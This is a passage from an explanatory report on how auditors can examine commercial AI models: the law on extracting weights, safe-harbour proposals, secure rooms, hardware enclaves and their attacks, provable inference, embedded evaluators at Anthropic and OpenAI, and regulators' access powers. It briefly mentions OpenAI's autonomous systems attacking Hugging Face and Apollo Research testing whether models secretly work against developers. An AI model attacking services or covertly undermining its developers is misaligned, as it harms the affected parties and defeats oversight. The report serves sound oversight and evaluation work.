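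When a provider hands over weights voluntarily, it can insist on secure storage, a deletion date and limits on who sees the results. An auditor who extracts them without permission has made no such promises, and the provider may not know there is a copy to protect. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues avoided most of these problems in their work on OpenAI's models by getting the company's permission and deleting the weights afterwards. But a provider with something to hide could refuse permission, and an auditor would most want to extract the weights in those cases.

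### Terms of service

The first legal obstacle is the contract. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to reverse engineer its services or try to discover its models' underlying components, except where the law overrides the ban. They also forbid using its models' output to develop competing models. Google's terms for the Gemini API prohibit extracting or replicating any part of the service, including parameter weights. The ban on competing models would rarely affect an auditor, but the bans on reverse engineering and extraction would.

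Customers normally have to accept such terms to get an account. If an auditor breaks them, the provider can close the account, which is quicker than going to court. It can also sue for breach of contract, but it would usually have to show what loss the auditor had caused. That might be hard if the auditor kept the weights secure and published only the findings.

### Trade secrets

Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The weights of a commercial model usually qualify. But the law forbids only certain ways of obtaining such information, and working it out from a product is often allowed.

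In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 prohibits acquiring a trade secret by "improper means", including theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy. The Act does not count reverse engineering as improper. An auditor who opened an account honestly and calculated the weights from the answers would therefore have a reasonable defence. That defence would be much weaker if the auditor had used a false identity, because the Act lists misrepresentation as an improper means.

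The law is less clear when a contract forbids reverse engineering. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a federal court in California dismissed a trade-secret claim against a company accused of reverse engineering software in breach of its licence. California law, like the federal Act, does not treat reverse engineering alone as improper, and the court held that breaching the licence did not change this. The software's owner could still sue for breach of contract. Other courts need not follow that decision.

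*Compulife Software v. Newman* is less encouraging for auditors. Compulife let the public look up life insurance prices on its website for free, one quotation at a time. A hacker working for a competitor used a program to collect more than 43 million quotations. In 2020, a federal appeals court held that taking enough publicly available quotations could amount to taking the secret database behind them, and in 2024 it upheld a ruling against the competitor. A provider could argue that millions of answers similarly reveal a model's weights. The auditor could reply that the competitor copied part of a database, whereas an extraction method calculates numbers that none of the answers contains, and that the auditor was not competing with anyone.

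Article 3 of the European Union's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive has a similar exception. People may acquire a trade secret by observing, studying, disassembling or testing a publicly available product. They may do the same with a product lawfully in their possession if no valid legal duty restricts them from acquiring the secret. According to the directive's introduction, contracts may forbid reverse engineering, but national or EU law may limit such contracts.

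This is hard to apply to a model behind an online service, whose customers receive answers but never possess the model. The model may count as publicly available because anyone who can open an account can test it, but lawyers could dispute whether the "product" is the model or only the service. They could also dispute whether a contractual ban matters for a publicly available product, since the condition about legal duties might apply only to products in someone's possession.

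Article 5 gives auditors another possible defence, because it protects people who acquire or disclose a trade secret to reveal misconduct or illegal activity, if they act to protect the general public interest. An auditor who extracted a model and proved unlawful discrimination might rely on this. The defence would be weaker for an auditor who found nothing wrong, and auditors can't know in advance what they will find.

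### Computer-access law

Researchers worry more about anti-hacking laws than about contracts, because breaking those laws can be a crime. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they were given. For years it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms was enough to violate the Act.

Recent decisions have narrowed the law. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), computer scientists wanted to test employment websites for discrimination by creating fictitious profiles, which the sites' terms prohibited. A federal court in Washington held that breaking such terms would not violate the Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court similarly held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database in return for money did not violate the Act, because he was entitled to use the database. The court treated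 access as either permitted or not, but did not decide whether a contract alone can deny it.

An auditor with an ordinary account is therefore probably safe from prosecution under the Act, even if the provider's terms forbid extraction. This changes if the provider closes the account. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company had broken the Act by continuing to use Facebook after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop and blocked its internet addresses. An auditor who returned under another name after a ban would face the same problem, and possibly a trade-secret claim for misrepresentation.

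In 2022, the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy defines such research as testing for security flaws, so someone looking for racial bias might not qualify. The policy also doesn't stop a provider from suing.

A 2013 EU directive requires member countries to make it a crime to get into a computer system without permission by defeating a security measure. According to its introduction, breaking terms of service should not, on its own, lead to criminal liability. In the EU too, an auditor who queries a model through a valid account seems to face more risk from civil law than from prosecution.

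### Proposals for a safe harbour

To remove the remaining uncertainty, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed a safe harbour in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. A safe harbour is a promise not to penalise people who meet certain conditions. They argued that the terms AI companies write to prevent misuse also discourage good-faith testing, because testers fear being sued or losing their accounts. They also argued that the companies' own access programmes were no substitute, because the companies choose who takes part.

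Under one proposal, companies would promise not to sue people for good-faith safety research that followed established rules for reporting flaws. They would also protect these researchers' accounts from suspension, for example by letting universities or other independent bodies decide who qualified. More than 100 people signed an open letter in support.

Lawmakers have not made these protections compulsory in the United States, so they depend on companies' consent. In October 2024, the Librarian of Congress rejected a related request for an exemption from US copyright law's ban on breaking digital locks. The Copyright Office had concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the providers' control over their own services, and that an exemption would not solve them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) called for standard reports of AI flaws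 and for every major provider to run a reporting programme with legal protection. In January 2026, HackerOne, which manages flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, published a safe harbour for AI research that its clients can adopt.

Critics of the companies' terms can point to a 2023 case in which the social network X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had published reports about hate speech on X, partly for collecting posts in breach of X's terms. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024 and wrote that it was about punishing the defendants for their speech. A smaller organisation might not have been able to afford the months of litigation. Researchers also find it hard to accept AI companies as defenders of intellectual property. As Johnson notes, media organisations and artists are suing American AI companies for training models on their work without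 permission or payment.

Providers can answer that a general exception for research would be easy to abuse. Anthropic's experience with fraudulent research accounts supports this argument, and even a sincere researcher may store a copy of the weights carelessly. Extraction is also harder to fit into a safe harbour than the jailbreaking and testing that Longpre and colleagues had in mind, because the researcher still holds the weights after filing the report. Reporting a jailbreak gives the provider something it can repair and leaves the researcher with little of value.

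This objection is strong for a large language model but much weaker for a credit-scoring network with a few thousand weights. For such a network, a safe harbour could require the auditor to register beforehand, encrypt the copy and delete it by a set date. An independent body would have to hold the register, because a provider that knew about the extraction in advance could refuse it or prepare its answers. No such arrangement exists, and an auditor who extracts weights without permission today risks at least losing the account and being sued over the contract.

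## What access can auditors get without extracting a model?

An auditor doesn't need to extract the weights if the provider cooperates, and some regulators can demand access even if the provider objects. In both cases the weights can stay on the provider's computers. The auditor either visits the provider or sends an analysis to run on those computers.

### Sending an analysis to the weights

Casper and colleagues propose research interfaces that would give auditors de facto white-box access. The auditor writes a program that uses the weights, the provider runs it on its own computer, and the auditor receives only the result. For a credit model, the auditor could submit a verification tool and a condition, such as that no applicant without debts scores above 0.70, and would receive a proof, a counterexample or "undecided". This can work for models far too large to extract, because the provider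 already has the weights.

Restricted versions of such interfaces already exist. OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 without seeing its weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research project, lets researchers read and change activations inside open models on its servers, including a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. The project has shown that remote analysis works on a large model, but it has not had to keep the weights secret, because anyone can download them.

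Keeping the weights secret is harder, because a detailed enough answer reveals them. Casper and colleagues warn about interfaces that return a weight multiplied by the activation it acts on. If the activation is 4 and the product is 8, the weight must be 2. Gradients can also reveal weights, as Milli and colleagues showed for small ReLU networks. Sharing a small subset of the weights would probably do little harm, though. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest letting providers object to particular requests and having someone rule on each objection. They also describe a scheme in which auditors develop their tests with full access to a mock model and mock data, then submit the finished tests to be run on the real ones.

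An interface doesn't show which model is behind it, so a lender could give auditors access to a fairer network than the one that scores its customers.

### Secure rooms

The provider can also invite auditors to its premises and let them work with the weights on a computer they can't take away or copy from. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear facility inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. On-site auditors can follow up a surprising result without waiting for the provider to approve a new type of request. The disadvantage is the cost of sending auditors there.

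Providers worry that visiting auditors will leak what they learn. Financial auditors address this risk with confidentiality clauses, training and legal rules on conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues argue that a provider's own employees may be a greater danger, because competitors regularly try to hire them. But they doubt that a company could make visiting auditors follow its rules as reliably as employees do without legal support.

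The auditor still has to check that the file in the room is the model that customers use. For a credit model, the auditor can send a few hundred ordinary applications to the public service and compare the scores with those from the file. A language model's answers vary, so the auditor would need a statistical comparison like the one by Gao and colleagues. Either check takes much less work than extraction, but it works only if the provider doesn't recognise the auditor's account.

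### Hardware enclaves

A hardware enclave is a protected part of a processor that keeps programs and data encrypted in memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read them. The chip can also sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software it has loaded. A provider could load its weights into an enclave, and an auditor could load secret test questions. Both would see the results, but neither would see what the other had loaded, so the provider couldn't prepare the model for the test.

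*Confidential Computing on nVIDIA H100 GPU* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found that the H100 chip's protected mode slowed most typical language model queries by less than 7%. The slowdown almost disappeared for the largest model tested, which had 70 billion parameters.

Security is a bigger problem. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device built from parts costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves, including keys that sign attestations. An attacker with an attestation key can sign a false statement about what a machine is running. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a model's provider usually has, and in an audit the provider may be the party whose honesty is in doubt. Running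 the enclave in a data centre that neither side controls would reduce the risk.

### Proofs that a particular model answered

Cryptography can show that an answer came from a particular model without requiring the auditor to trust the hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short string calculated from the weights. Nobody can work out the weights from it, and the provider can't later find different weights that match it. With each answer, the provider can send a proof that the committed model produced it, which the auditor can check without access to the weights. A proof that reveals nothing except that a statement is true is called a zero-knowledge proof.

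These proofs used to be practical only for small models. In 2024, the system zkLLM could prove an answer from a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a faster system, FlashProve, which researchers at Anthropic built with colleagues at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reported the costs:

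| Step | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 graphics processor |
| Size of a proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 megabytes |
| Checking that proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| Computing compared with ordinary use | About 72 times as much per graphics processor, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

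A provider that serves a model with 100 graphics processors would need roughly 7,200 to prove every answer. Proving only the answers used in an audit takes less computation. The fairness audit described earlier, which measures the gap between two groups to within one percentage point, takes 38,400 queries. If each query is 1,024 tokens long, one H100 could produce the proofs in about four days, and they would fill 720 gigabytes.

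Checking a random sample would take even less computation. Suppose the provider secretly uses another model for 1% of its answers. If the auditor picks 300 answers at random after the provider has given them, and asks for proofs, there is a 95% chance that the provider can't prove at least one. One H100 could produce 300 proofs in about 47 minutes. The provider would have to store whatever it needs to prove old answers.

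The proofs are only as reliable as the program that checks them. The FlashProve team wrote one checker in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and a faster one in C++, and both gave the same result on every test proof. But Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe exactly the same system. The program that produces the proofs hasn't been formally verified. A bug in it shouldn't make a sound checker accept a false proof, but it could leak information about the weights.

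A proof of this kind doesn't show whether the committed model is safe or fair, but an auditor could inspect the weights in a secure room and calculate the commitment from the same file. Customers who received proofs matching that commitment would know they were using the audited model. For small networks, some proofs also cover fairness. FairProof, published in 2024, lets a lender prove to an applicant that its secret network would treat similar people alike.

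### Evaluators inside the companies

The largest AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators work in their offices. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release comes too late. Its main example is the attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. That attack happened much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which auditors can't learn about from the weights.

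#### METR at Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and a workspace at Anthropic.

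Anthropic can require some redactions, but *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto METR's conclusions. These terms are better than those for METR's earlier review of part of Anthropic's August risk report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), when Anthropic could have blocked publication altogether, though it removed nothing.

METR's first large report from inside Anthropic examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks, along with internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. This is outside-the-box access, and METR could not have answered its question from Claude's weights alone.

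METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, disclose that there were redactions, and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 because the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the report but did not rule out showing it to the committee in confidence. Byrne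 asked for a copy by December 11.

#### Four assessors at OpenAI

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collected the published terms, and two of the organisations described their own in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

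| Organisation | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models and checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training | Model internals, which it analyses on its own platform |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Samples from the run's checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records |
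| Transluce | Review OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models, including raw reasoning, and selected tests |

A checkpoint is a version of the weights saved during training. The assessors work in a secure environment at OpenAI, so access to a checkpoint doesn't include keeping a copy. Goodfire's task is closest to what an auditor would do with recovered weights, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

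OpenAI can ask the assessors to remove confidential information and to delay publication. It may ask Apollo Research to leave out evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or independent evidence supports it. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will report publicly which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

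Critics say the assessors' access falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce, one of the assessors, says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits on Apollo Research's access might prevent it from reaching a definite conclusion.

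All these arrangements, like much government testing, depend on the company's consent. In September, Anthropic reportedly declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). But a minister said in a written answer on December 3 that the institute continues to test the world's most capable models before their release (UK Parliament, 2026, *USA: Anthropic*).

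### What regulators can demand

The European Union gives some authorities a right to look inside AI systems. The main powers are in its AI Act and its Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms:

| Provision | Who has the power | What they can see | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 74 | National market surveillance authorities | Documentation and data used to develop high-risk systems | Access must be necessary for their tasks |
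| AI Act, Article 74 | National market surveillance authorities | Source code of high-risk systems | They need it to check compliance, and other tests have failed or proved insufficient |
| AI Act, Annex VII | Notified bodies, which certify some systems before sale | The trained model, including its parameters | They need it to check compliance, and all other reasonable means have failed |
| AI Act, Article 92 | European Commission, through its AI Office | General-purpose models, through an interface or other technical means, including source code | The provider's information is insufficient, or the model may pose a systemic risk |
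| Digital Services Act, Articles 69 and 72 | European Commission | Algorithms and databases of very large platforms and search engines | An inspection or monitoring under the Act |

#### Credit models under the AI Act

Only Annex VII mentions parameters. Source code normally means the program that trains or runs a network, and the weights are in a separate file, so a provider could argue that a right to see the source code doesn't include the weights. Annex VII would rarely help with a credit model, because the Act lets providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance without a notified body.

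Under Article 14 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, national authorities can also acquire samples of a product under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them to find violations. Article 74 of the AI Act allows them to use this power remotely. An authority could argue that this permits it to open an ordinary account with a lender's scoring service and calculate the network's weights from its answers. The cover identity would make it harder for the lender to prepare special answers. But the regulation was written mainly for physical goods, and a court might not accept that answers from an online service are a product sample.

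The Act classifies credit scoring as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so Article 74 would give an authority no special access to a bank's fraud detector. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them for uses such as credit scoring until December 2027 at the latest.

#### Large models and platforms

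The AI Office can appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose models such as GPT-6 or Claude. Its request for access has to give reasons and a deadline, and a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to explain how their algorithms work if a regulator asks. It also gives approved researchers access to internal data for studying systemic risks, such as threats to elections or public health. This data may show what a recommendation system did, but the researchers have no general right to the system's weights.

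#### Bills in the US Congress

The United States has no comparable law for AI models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, although most of its measures would start only after 18 months. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. All three concern the most capable models, so they would do little for an auditor of a small credit network.

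### Extraction and the other routes

The table compares what each route could offer at its best:

| Route | What the auditor can examine | Needs the provider's consent | Evidence that customers get the same model | Risk of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter extraction | Weights of some small networks | No, though the terms of use may forbid it | Strong, unless the provider recognises the auditor | High, because the auditor holds a copy |
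| Research interface | Results of white-box analyses | Yes | None | Low, if the results don't reveal weights |
| Secure room | Weights, and possibly documents | Yes | Good, if the auditor also queries the public service | Low |
| Hardware enclave | Results of agreed tests | Yes | Good, if customers' answers also come from an attested enclave | Low |
| Cryptographic proof | Nothing inside the model | Yes | Very strong, for answers that come with a proof | Very low |
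| Embedded evaluators | Staff, records and unreleased models, within agreed limits | Yes | Good, if they can inspect the live systems | Low |
| Regulators' powers | Documents and data, sometimes source code or parameters | No | Good, if the authority can inspect the live systems | Low |

Nobody can recover a large language model's weights from queries, so extraction can't replace the other forms of access. For a small credit network, a secure room is better than extraction in almost every respect. The auditor gets the exact weights in minutes, including those of neurons that queries would miss, and can look for a hidden signature check that an extracted copy would lack. Extraction's main advantage is that the provider doesn't have to agree to it.

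That advantage matters less to a regulator that can impose a fine than to other auditors. Companies have good reasons to refuse access. Casper and colleagues point out that deeper access can expose poor performance or careless risk management, and so lead to legal liability. A provider that expects a bad result can keep the auditor out unless the law requires it to give access.

### Journalists, claimants and small regulators

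Journalists have almost no right to see inside a private company's model. ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, the best-known journalistic audit of an algorithm, used a public-records request to get thousands of defendants' scores from a Florida sheriff's office. Private lenders don't have to answer such requests. Approved researchers under the Digital Services Act must belong to a research organisation, which excludes most newsrooms. The Act also lets some researchers outside universities use publicly accessible platform data, but that data doesn't include a model's internals.

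People harmed by an algorithm can sometimes get an explanation. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian case in which a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of how the system had used their data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the company says the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see, so the customer may never see the weights even if a judge does.

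The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold after December 9, 2026, also let courts order companies to disclose evidence about faulty software. If a company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. But the rules cover injuries, damaged property and lost data, so they wouldn't help someone whose only harm was being refused a loan.

American claimants can ask a court for evidence once they have sued, but they first need a case strong enough to get that far. In 2017, a federal judge in Houston let teachers go to trial against a school district that used secret software to rate their performance, because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. The district then settled. The teachers had a union to pay for the lawsuit and a public employer with a constitutional duty to treat them fairly, but someone rejected by a private lender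 may have neither.

Under Article 77 of the AI Act, a small regulator such as a national equality body can request a high-risk system's documentation. If the documents don't settle whether the system discriminates, the regulator can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test. But it can't demand the source code, and it may have no staff who could analyse a network's weights if it received them.
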